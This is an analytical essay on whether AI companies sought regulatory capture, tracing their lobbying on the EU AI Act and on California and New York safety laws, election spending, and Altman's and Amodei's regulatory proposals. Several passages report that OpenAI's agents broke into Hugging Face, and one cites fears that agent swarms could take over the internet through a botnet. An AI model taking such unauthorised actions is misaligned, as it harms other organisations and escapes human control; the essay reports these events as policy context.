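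Yew and Judge offer only one partial success as evidence that industry lobbying got results. In 2021 Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final law exempted it, except for high-risk and certain other uses. Google also argued that privacy technology would make the draft's data requirements difficult to meet, but the final law contains no explicit exemption for this. Many others lobbied over the Act, so it isn't clear that Google's request led to the open-source exemption.

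### Who testified in the Senate

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach writes that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, which supplied ten of 16. The industry was the largest group, but "overwhelmingly" is too strong. The paper's appendix lists 21 witnesses, eight of whom worked for technology companies at the time, including Altman, Amodei and executives from Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM. Leach classifies three more, including Bengio, as partly from the industry, and another two had left it.

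Leach found that senators took up three beliefs expressed by industry witnesses: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it to protect American values. Altman said that future tools might help cure cancer, but admitted that current ones couldn't. At the next hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without Altman's qualification.

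According to Leach, these beliefs pushed aside present harms, including scams that target older people and the pollution that AI causes in Black communities. If so, the distraction came from competition with China and promises of cures, rather than from the talk of catastrophe that the distraction claim blames. The hearings did cover some present harms, since one of the six was about journalism and another about election deepfakes.

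The senators did hear warnings of catastrophe. Bengio and Russell, who had both signed the pause letter, testified with Amodei at the second hearing. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but he said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". He compared the situation to a gold rush. Leach sees this as an example of the belief in inevitability, but Blumenthal may only have meant that a pause lacked the votes in Congress.

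Leach quotes representative passages but doesn't count how often each belief came up, so readers can't tell how much time the senators spent on benefits, present harms or extinction. It is also hard to show that the senators learned their optimism from the industry, because Russell, one of the best-known safety advocates, told them that human-level AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion.

### Whose evidence reached regulators

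Anyone can comment on a rule that a federal agency is considering. Legal scholars have worried that companies could use these comments to overwhelm officials with more technical material than they can check, a problem known as information capture. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 proposed AI regulations and requests for information from ten federal agencies. They used language models to extract the sources that each comment cited.

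In comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than most other organisations. Universities cited about 2.4 times as many, civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual companies, so companies may be leaving the legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

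Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. This fits Wei's interviews, in which only one interviewee mentioned companies overloading officials with information, while nine mentioned companies managing it, usually by holding it back. A count of citations would not show that a company had kept its training data secret.

Thirty-eight organisations, about 5 per cent of the commenters in this part of the study, made 55 per cent of all citations to a commenter's own material. They were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations, so heavy self-citation wasn't limited to industry.

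The study provides little evidence about ordinary citizens. Tran and colleagues left out comments shorter than two pages because, they said, these seldom contain much substance. This removed 10,452 of the 13,698 comments they had gathered, and individuals had written at least 8,327 of those. Governments may not give such comments much attention either. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares consultations on AI in three countries. It concludes that policymakers are not really listening to citizens' worries, even though in Australia individuals made up 36 per cent of respondents and firms 24 per cent.

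Citations are also a poor measure of influence. A link to a website might lead to a detailed technical report or to an advertisement, and a company with good access to officials may influence them without citations. Tran and colleagues mention a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. They also cite earlier research that found businesses had more influence on final rules than other commenters.

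### Counting attempts

All these studies are better at finding attempts to influence policy than at showing whether those attempts succeeded. Suppose one company asks for ten changes to a bill and gets none, while another asks for one and gets it. A count of attempts would make the first company look ten times as influential. It would also miss a third company that asked for nothing because officials already agreed with it.

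The studies aren't fully independent. Birhane and colleagues drew on Wei and colleagues in their review of earlier research, and most of these researchers set out to look for harmful influence. The study by Tran and colleagues is the most useful check, because its method could easily have shown businesses submitting very large amounts of evidence to regulators but did not.

Still, the interviews, the news articles, the examples from Yew and Judge and the Senate hearings all point to companies arguing for lighter rules in the name of innovation, competition with China or scientific uncertainty. That supports the claim that the industry has *attempted* corrosive capture, which Carpenter and Moss define as getting rules weakened, delayed or dropped. It also gives some support to the cover claim, to the extent that companies used voluntary safety measures to argue against binding ones. The evidence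 gives very little support to Andreessen and Sacks's version, in which companies use fear of catastrophe to obtain strict rules that hurt their rivals. The best evidence for that version here is one former staffer's account of why large companies might want their own practices made law.

That version would be hard to detect with these methods if only one or two companies were pursuing it. A strategy peculiar to Anthropic could go unnoticed in 100 articles about the whole industry, and an interviewee asked about AI companies in general might never mention it. Testing it requires tracking what one company does on a specific bill, from the first draft to the final vote.

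## What companies did when safety laws were proposed

Four measures make that kind of tracking possible: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act. Companies stated many of their positions in signed letters, and the bills changed before they were voted on, so one can often see which clauses a company wanted removed. If leading developers were seeking protection from competitors, one would expect them to have asked for strict duties and opposed exemptions for small firms. They mostly asked for lighter duties, though by late 2026 OpenAI was asking for heavier ones.

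### The European Union's AI Act

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since August 2025. Developers have to document each model, publish a summary of its training data and adopt a copyright policy. If a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train, the law presumes it poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it for dangers, reduce them, secure the model and report serious incidents. Open-source models below that threshold are exempt from most of the paperwork.

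OpenAI had lobbied over an earlier draft. In September 2022, when European officials were considering whether to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk, the company sent them a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. Time magazine published the paper in June 2023. The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved that year did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. In spring 2023, Altman was touring the world and calling for regulation. In May he also said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, but he took the remark back within days.

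These positions are not quite contradictory, because Altman's public calls were about future systems far more capable than GPT-3, and hardly anyone thought GPT-3 could cause a catastrophe. The high-risk label would have brought expensive duties that OpenAI could bear more easily than a start-up. OpenAI argued against the label, although a company looking for a barrier to entry had a good reason to accept it.

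Mistral, then a small, new French developer, also lobbied against the rules. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing them with codes of conduct. Stigler's theory predicts that newcomers resist costly rules, so Mistral's position fits the capture claim better than OpenAI's.

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on how developers can comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, and Meta refused. Signing is weak evidence of enthusiasm for the Act, because the Act binds companies whether or not they sign. That November the Commission proposed postponing the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses. When OpenAI asked Congress for national rules on testing and incident reporting in September 2026, the EU had just agreed to scale back a similar system, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for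 mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

### The California bill that Newsom vetoed

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Developers would have had to make sure they could shut a model down, take "reasonable care" that it didn't cause a catastrophe, and send the state's attorney general a statement of compliance. Those that didn't comply could have faced lawsuits and civil penalties, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*. The bill also provided for outside audits.

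The bill exempted start-ups that spent less than 100 million dollars on a model. Opponents said that this threshold was arbitrary and could shift until it covered start-ups too. They also said that the bill favoured closed models over open ones. This objection had some merit, since a developer can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded, but the amended bill required developers to shut down only the copies they controlled.

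Anthropic offered its support on condition that lawmakers amended the bill. Its list, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* summarises, included:

- no penalties for violations unless they led to harm or an imminent risk to public safety;
- no new state agency for frontier models;
- no duty on cloud companies to check the identity of customers who buy large amounts of computing power;
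- no criminal penalties.

A committee of the state assembly adopted part of the list on 15 August. In a letter to Newsom six days later, Anthropic (2024) described the result as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The company thought the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, but was "not certain of this".

It is hard to find a bootlegger in this exchange, because Anthropic's amendments would have lowered the burden on every covered developer, including its closest rivals. The amendments also put Anthropic at odds with safety advocates, since the political arm of the Center for AI Safety had co-sponsored the bill. A critic could fairly say that Anthropic was protecting itself from penalties, but that would be corrosive capture, the opposite of what Sacks later accused the company of.

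On the same day, OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter marked "OPPOSE". Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the bill could slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that rules should come from the federal government. Wiener answered that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). ThePrint reported that Google and Meta had also sent him letters of concern. Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm Andreessen co-founded, campaigned against the bill.

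California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He said that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models proved just as dangerous. OpenAI's lobbyists had urged him to veto the bill, but some independent critics had raised the same objection he did, so he could have reached the same decision without being lobbied.

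The capture claim doesn't easily explain why Google and Meta fought the bill, since they could have met its requirements more easily than almost anyone. In December 2024 the Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, argued that if talk of extinction served big technology companies, their leaders should have been spreading it, but Musk was the only current head of one who had said explicitly that AI could end humanity. The newsletter also retells a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. In 2014 Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting and tried to get him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm with AI. Zuckerberg evidently expected such warnings to lead to rules that his company wouldn't like.

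### The narrower law that Newsom signed

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September and which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risk, but prescribes much less about how they must handle it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes its core as disclosure and transparency duties, which include adopting and publishing a safety framework. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than 500 million dollars in yearly revenue, the same threshold as in the earlier example of compliance costs.

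California's AI safety bill no longer included outside audits, as Wiener acknowledged in Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill, with safety and liability provisions traded away. Late amendments also narrowed which employees qualify for whistleblower protection, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

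While SB 53 was pending, OpenAI tried to avoid most of its requirements. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) is a letter to Newsom from Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer and a former Democratic strategist. It asked California to consider a developer compliant if it had signed the European code of practice or "a safety-oriented agreement" (quoted in PYMNTS) with a US federal agency. OpenAI had made such an agreement with a federal agency in August 2024, so under its own proposal it would probably have met California's requirements before the law existed. The same was true of Anthropic, which had a similar agreement, but Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 without asking for this.

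Within a year of the narrowing, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and SB 53 didn't cover the incident. Wiener told Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that this had been a mistake. Nobody can tell whether the original SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in, but the gap is unusually concrete evidence of what the weaker law missed.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

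In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI. Encode, formerly the youth group Encode Justice, had co-sponsored SB 53 and had joined the Future of Life Institute's letter two years earlier. Several other nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas too.

Kwon said the demands were part of a lawsuit in which Musk was trying to stop OpenAI from restructuring as a for-profit company. Encode had filed a brief in the case opposing the restructuring, and Kwon said this raised fair questions about who was funding Encode. Calvin denied that Musk had any part in Encode.

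The explanation accounts for questions about money, but less well for a demand for Calvin's private communications about SB 53. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* describes the subpoena simply as one over his work on that law.

Either way, the episode is evidence against the idea that safety advocates and AI companies form a single bloc. OpenAI treated these advocates as opponents and apparently suspected that they were serving a competitor's interests. But this is evidence only about OpenAI, and Anthropic began giving advocates large sums a few months later.

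### The RAISE Act

New York assemblyman Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which the state legislature passed in June 2025. It applies only to the largest developers, who must publish a yearly account of how they assess and reduce the risk of catastrophe and disclose serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can sue a company that fails to report or makes false statements, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*.

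Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature accept changes she had negotiated, as IAPP notes. The best-documented change is to the fines.

| | As Bores and Gounardes proposed | As amended | Amended fine for a company with $10 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First violation | $10 million | $1 million | 0.01% of a year's revenue |
| Later violations | up to $30 million | up to $3 million | up to 0.03% |

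Even the original fines would have been small for a company of that size. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows how similar the California and New York laws have become. California caps its penalties at 1 million dollars per violation, so New York is still stricter on repeat offences.

Lehane told Politico in May 2026 that OpenAI had been particularly successful in shaping both laws through the governors, whom he called "incredibly important". He said Newsom and Hochul worried about losing their states' share of the AI economy. Calvin, on the opposing side, similarly said that OpenAI had worked consistently to weaken both California bills and had watered down New York's by pressing Hochul to copy California. Newsom's spokesperson called any suggestion that one company had engineered his decisions false and "a slap in the face" to the people who had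 worked on the laws.

A lobbyist has reason to exaggerate his own influence, and Calvin has reason to blame OpenAI, but the agreement between these two opponents is still some evidence. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the RAISE Act is probably the closest to a proven case of capture in this record, because the law moved towards the industry's position, the industry pressed for the change, and its chief lobbyist took credit. It is still unclear whether the weaker version left the public worse off and whether Hochul would have wanted it anyway. The capture would also be corrosive, meaning that it weakened regulation, so it doesn't support the charge that companies use fear to obtain strict laws.

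Anthropic's role is harder to classify. Its co-founder Jack Clark said in June 2025 that the company had no official position on the bill and worried about the burden on smaller companies. That concern is hard to reconcile with the charge that Anthropic wanted to get rid of smaller competitors. When Hochul signed the amended version, Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed it.

### Two political networks and Alex Bores

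Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), began work in August 2025. It seeks a single national framework for AI in place of state rules. By its own account, it raised $125 million in the second half of that year (HR NEWS, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, 2026). About $100 million came from sources tied to Andreessen Horowitz, and $25 million came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. OpenAI itself gave nothing and has stressed its independence from the group, but its global policy chief reportedly helped conceive it (Los Angeles Times, *I got crushed*, 2026).

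Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, co-founded a rival network, Public First, to counter it. Anthropic pledged 20 million dollars in February 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). By September, Public First Action had raised 80 million, half of it from Anthropic, as Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported. Carson told Fortune (2026) that his side had raised 30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave anything, and that the fight was between "two philosophical movements". Some of Public First's other donors are anonymous, so outsiders can't fully check his account of the funding.

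Meta acted separately and concentrated on the states. It put $20 million into a super PAC in California and $45 million into another, the American Technology Excellence Project. Politico found that super PACs backed by Meta and Google had spent $10.7 million on ten California legislative races by May 2026.

Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would oppose Bores's run for Congress in Manhattan, while Hochul was still deciding what to do with his bill. The group opposed the original RAISE Act but accepted the amended one, according to AP's *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026). It still opposed Bores and called his views extreme. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, said that Anthropic and its investors were trying to buy the seat. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor who pledged about 3.5 million dollars for Bores,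 said he got involved because of OpenAI's threats.

*Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (Gioino, 2026) reports that outside groups spent more than $40 million on the race, making it the most expensive House primary of the cycle. Bores lost on 23 June. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the final figures for the two networks.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
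|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Spending on the Bores race | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Public First spent nearly twice as much on Bores as Leading the Future spent against him, so money alone can't explain his defeat. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, which inflates its success rate. It lost badly in South Carolina, where it spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate, even though Republicans usually win the state easily. Public First helped elect Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, but nobody knows how they would have done without its support.

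A super PAC can also buy influence without winning if it frightens other politicians away from the subject, as Bores warned. But he told Gioino in September that seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since his defeat, and 16 members of Congress in the week after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. All of them were Democrats. By then Bores had launched a nonprofit, Who Decides, with $10 million to help groups that Democrats trust develop their own positions on AI.

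Both networks also became less visible as the general election approached. An Intercept analysis, summarised by HR NEWS, found that they had spent 50.7 million dollars on primaries and that only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had planned from the start to run advertisements about immigration and the economy, often without mentioning AI, which fits polls showing that AI was a low priority for voters.

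The money also didn't reliably buy agreement. Leading the Future spent over 2 million dollars on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Brockman cancelled a second gift of 25 million dollars after protests from OpenAI's own employees, and the investor Ron Conway said he wouldn't donate again. But influencing Congress may cost less than the spending on elections suggests. Jesse Hunt, the group's spokesman, pointed out that a law on AI needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a network trying to block a strict law has to persuade far fewer senators than one trying to pass it.

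### OpenAI changes course

Meyer (2025) reported in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* that OpenAI had asked the federal government in March 2025 to free it from state AI laws. By spring 2026 Congress had done nothing, and OpenAI turned to the states. Lehane calls the plan "reverse federalism". If enough large states passed matching laws, they would create a national standard that Congress could later adopt. He said the model was data privacy, where industry lobbyists had secured nearly identical state laws that prevented people from suing over violations.

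OpenAI then supported two very different bills in Illinois within about two months. The first, SB 3444, would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes if they met certain conditions. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has helped legislators draft liability bills, told Fortune (2026) that the conditions were very weak and the protection nearly total, and called the approach "pretty indefensible". OpenAI said the approach reduced the risk of serious harm. Its support for SB 3444 fits the charge that safety advocacy is a cover for corporate interests better than any other position in this record, because the bill would have shielded the company from liability for the disasters it warned about.

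The second bill, SB 315, requires the largest developers to undergo independent audits, the provision that California had dropped. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google, opposed it, objecting to "untested auditors", according to SoylentNews. Calvin, who had expected OpenAI to ask for the California model, which has no audits, said he was pleasantly surprised. Illinois enacted the bill, which takes effect in January 2027.

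Anthropic's head of state lobbying, Cesar Fernandez, said that SB 315 mirrored tests the leading companies were already doing, and set a baseline for "every leading AI developer". This resembles the strategy that a former congressional staffer had described to Wei, of turning a company's existing practices into law. But SB 315 doesn't cover small developers, so the extra cost would fall on Anthropic's very large rivals. A law that makes Meta or xAI match Anthropic's testing might give Anthropic an advantage, but a sincere safety advocate would want the same law.

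In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security, and to tighten their own cybersecurity throughout development (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

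The strongest evidence for the classic capture claim comes from statements about OpenAI's new safeguards. OpenAI said they had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune (2026) that competitors might not be able to absorb such costs as easily.

There are two reasons to doubt that OpenAI was trying to burden its rivals. First, it had just suffered a public disaster, and a company in that position might propose the same rules out of alarm or to repair its reputation. Second, it asked for exemptions for start-ups and small developers, whereas a company trying to burden its rivals, like Yandle's bootlegger, would want start-ups included. Lehane (2026) wrote in September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, that safety requirements should apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories"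 at the frontier.

In the same post, OpenAI endorsed four California bills that the legislature had already passed. SB 813 sets up a way to designate independent organisations that can assess AI risks, and AB 1405 creates registration and independence rules for AI auditors. SB 1119 protects young people who use companion chatbots, which act as a friend, partner or fictional character, and AB 1864 requires companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the day of the announcement, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, so OpenAI's support can hardly have decided the outcome.

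Lehane also wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53 and the RAISE Act. This is true of the amended version of the RAISE Act, but it leaves out the August 2025 letter on SB 53. He was more candid about the four new bills, admitting that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

Critics point out, as Politico did, that the favoured laws contain few serious penalties and little new liability for catastrophic harm. The September package doesn't change that. SB 813, as Lehane describes it, creates a supply of qualified assessors, while OpenAI would still rather have Congress make the assessments compulsory. Bores's own plan, described in Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026), shares a good deal with OpenAI's, including independent testing and mandatory incident reports. Unlike OpenAI's package,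 it would also tax large AI companies to pay for an "AI dividend".

Meanwhile, Brockman's money was still funding a super PAC that wanted Congress to override state laws. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, thinks the positions are consistent once one adds OpenAI's request for federal rules, because in every forum the company is trying to be the one who "holds the pen". That description seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the company would write strict or soft rules.

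### Which companies fit which pattern

The table shows the companies' positions on all four measures. "Unclear" means the company took no firm public position of its own. The word appears frequently partly because trade groups often speak for their members on state bills.

| | EU rules for general-purpose models | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Argued against a high-risk label (2022), signed the code (2025) | Opposed | Asked for substitute ways to comply (2025), asked for additions (2026) | Pressed for the California model, according to Calvin; welcomed the amended law |
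| Anthropic | Signed the code | Asked for lighter enforcement, then gave cautious approval | Endorsed | Worried about small firms, then welcomed the amended law |
| Google | Asked for an open-source exemption (2021), signed the code | Objected | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta | Refused to sign the code | Objected | Unclear | Unclear |
| Microsoft | Signed the code | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Unclear | Opposed | Unclear | Funded the super PAC that opposed the original bill |

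No company in the table consistently sought strict rules and fought exemptions for smaller firms. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz fit the pattern of weakening rules, and so does their election spending. Google fits it too, though the evidence is thinner. Microsoft's record is too sparse to judge.

Anthropic fits neither pattern well. It has supported more regulation than any other company here and has funded politicians who want it, which makes Sacks's accusation plausible. But it asked for lighter enforcement when SB 1047 threatened real penalties, and it backed laws that leave start-ups almost untouched. Its conduct could reflect sincere concern combined with ordinary caution about lawsuits, or a wish to bind its largest rivals to standards it already meets. Its positions on these bills don't show which explanation is right. Its position on a law that cost it more than its rivals would be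 a better test.

OpenAI fits the pattern of weakening proposed safety laws from 2022 until the spring of 2026, and has been moving away from it since. The least flattering explanation for this change is that, as the railway lawyer Olney argued, nominal supervision can satisfy the public. Lehane told Politico that a government role "gives confidence to the public about the nature of this technology", and that strong rules could help to reverse public opposition to AI. But compulsory audits and monitoring during training go beyond the supervision Olney had in mind.

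Massachusetts is an early test of how far the change goes. According to Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, the state's legislators were drafting what would be the strictest state safeguards in the country, and OpenAI warned in August 2026 that they would cause confusion. Three weeks later Lehane wrote that the company supported the independent audits in the state's frontier safety legislation, but he did not say it supported the rest.

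## Requests for regulation, financial ties and costly choices as evidence of motive

Besides taking positions on particular bills, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have described in general terms the regulation they want. Both companies have also delayed work, which they describe as a real sacrifice. Critics reply that a company risks little by asking for oversight if its own investors fund the overseers.

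### Altman's licence

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability. The agency could revoke the licence of a developer that broke its safety standards. He also wanted independent audits.

The request for licensing best fits the capture claim, because OpenAI had the best-known model in the world and a licence is a clear barrier to entry. But Altman also told the senators that he didn't want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects, which someone trying to block competitors would have had reason to omit.

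Sam Altman later backed away from his 2023 request. In May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that it would be disastrous to make companies get government approval before they release a model. OpenAI had more serious rivals by then, including the Chinese developer DeepSeek, so a barrier to entry would have been worth more to it than in 2023. His reversal is therefore hard to explain if he first asked for regulation to keep competitors out. It is just as hard to explain if he asked out of fear of catastrophe, because AI had become more capable in the meantime.

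Perhaps Altman told each committee roughly what it wanted to hear. Many senators were worried about AI in 2023, and in 2025 they wanted to beat China. He may also have changed his mind about whether a licensing agency would work. Neither explanation requires a plan to shut out competitors.

### What Amodei asked for

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) explained why Anthropic had until then asked only for modest measures such as transparency laws. He now wanted compulsory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse the company of locking in its dominance or using scary scenarios as marketing.

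Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and companies coordinate on the pace of AI development, and that the United States seek an agreement with China.

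Amodei also said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world. He compared studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

The second essay came out on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises its five principles:

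- Companies assess risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release, and they publish serious incidents.
- A government agency, or outsiders it authorises, tests and audits the models. The authorities can block release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators work inside the companies with almost the same access as employees.
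- A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the agency can extend the wait.
- The authorities can stop the training or deployment of a model that reaches a given level of capability without safeguards to match.

OpenAI published its own statement on the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and Greg Brockman. In it, OpenAI proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and asks developers to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Altman wrote on X that this was "not a natural position for me".

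The statement is weak evidence about OpenAI's motives because it names no law and nobody to enforce the limits, and a company that wanted to sound responsible could have published the same thing. Amodei, by contrast, named powers that a government could use against Anthropic. If Congress drafts a 90-day wait and Anthropic's lobbyists try to cut it to 14 days, anyone could compare the lobbyists' position with his essay.

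Amodei has asked for increasingly strict regulation, and two explanations fit this equally well. He says the danger grew, but Anthropic's lead also grew over the same period, and a leading company has more to protect.

### Sacks's case

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of frightening people to get regulation. By September 2026 he chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints a much better argument, which he posted the day after Amodei's first essay appeared.

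He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, that they have a duopoly by any reasonable measure, and that they say their lead is widening. If their unreleased models frighten them, he argued, they should slow down, and he would support that, but they should stop pretending they need permission to do so.

He thought the rest of what they wanted would simply benefit them. Suspending antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to compete less, would let them form a cartel, and an approval process would replace product liability. METR, the nonprofit that Amodei named as a possible evaluator, was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", and the two companies wanted such evaluators to police competitors who weren't even at the frontier.

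Sacks added that slowing down was good business anyway, because a company whose model enabled a damaging cyberattack would face enormous liability, and because customers would happily give up some power for reliability after the Hugging Face break-in. He said the companies would earn goodwill if they slowed down without demanding their preferred rules in return. If they didn't, he said, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

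Amodei's own essay strengthens this case. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That worries an antitrust lawyer, because a joint slowdown saves the leading companies money and keeps them ahead. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability, whereas the waiver in Amodei's essay was narrow.

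### Can one company slow down alone?

Suppose two AI companies each earn 10 billion dollars a year while they race. If both slow down, they spend less on training and earn 12 billion each. If only one slows down, its customers leave, so it earns 6 billion and its rival earns 15.

A company that cares only about profit and a company that fears a catastrophe would both want an agreement, the second because slowing down alone would cost it 4 billion dollars and leave its rival free to build the dangerous model. This also explains why the employees who signed the July letter thought that competition stops any company from slowing down alone. Wanting an agreement therefore doesn't show whether it would be a cartel or a safety pact.

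Sacks would presumably answer that a duopoly doesn't have this problem, because each company can follow the other's example. Google's conduct that autumn is evidence against this argument. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last one ranks first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down a lot, Google would probably take the lead.

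The companies acted to some extent before getting permission. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to outside evaluators. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he also wrote that companies should voluntarily set standards together while laws were pending. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption, and Lehane then confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

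On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, for agreeing to slow down the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, points out that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs object only to the agreement and accept that each company may slow down by itself, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

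Their position is close to Sacks's, but it doesn't depend on his theory of motive, because sincere people can also form an illegal cartel. The suit also gives Amodei a good reason to have asked for a waiver, although he may not need a broad one. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

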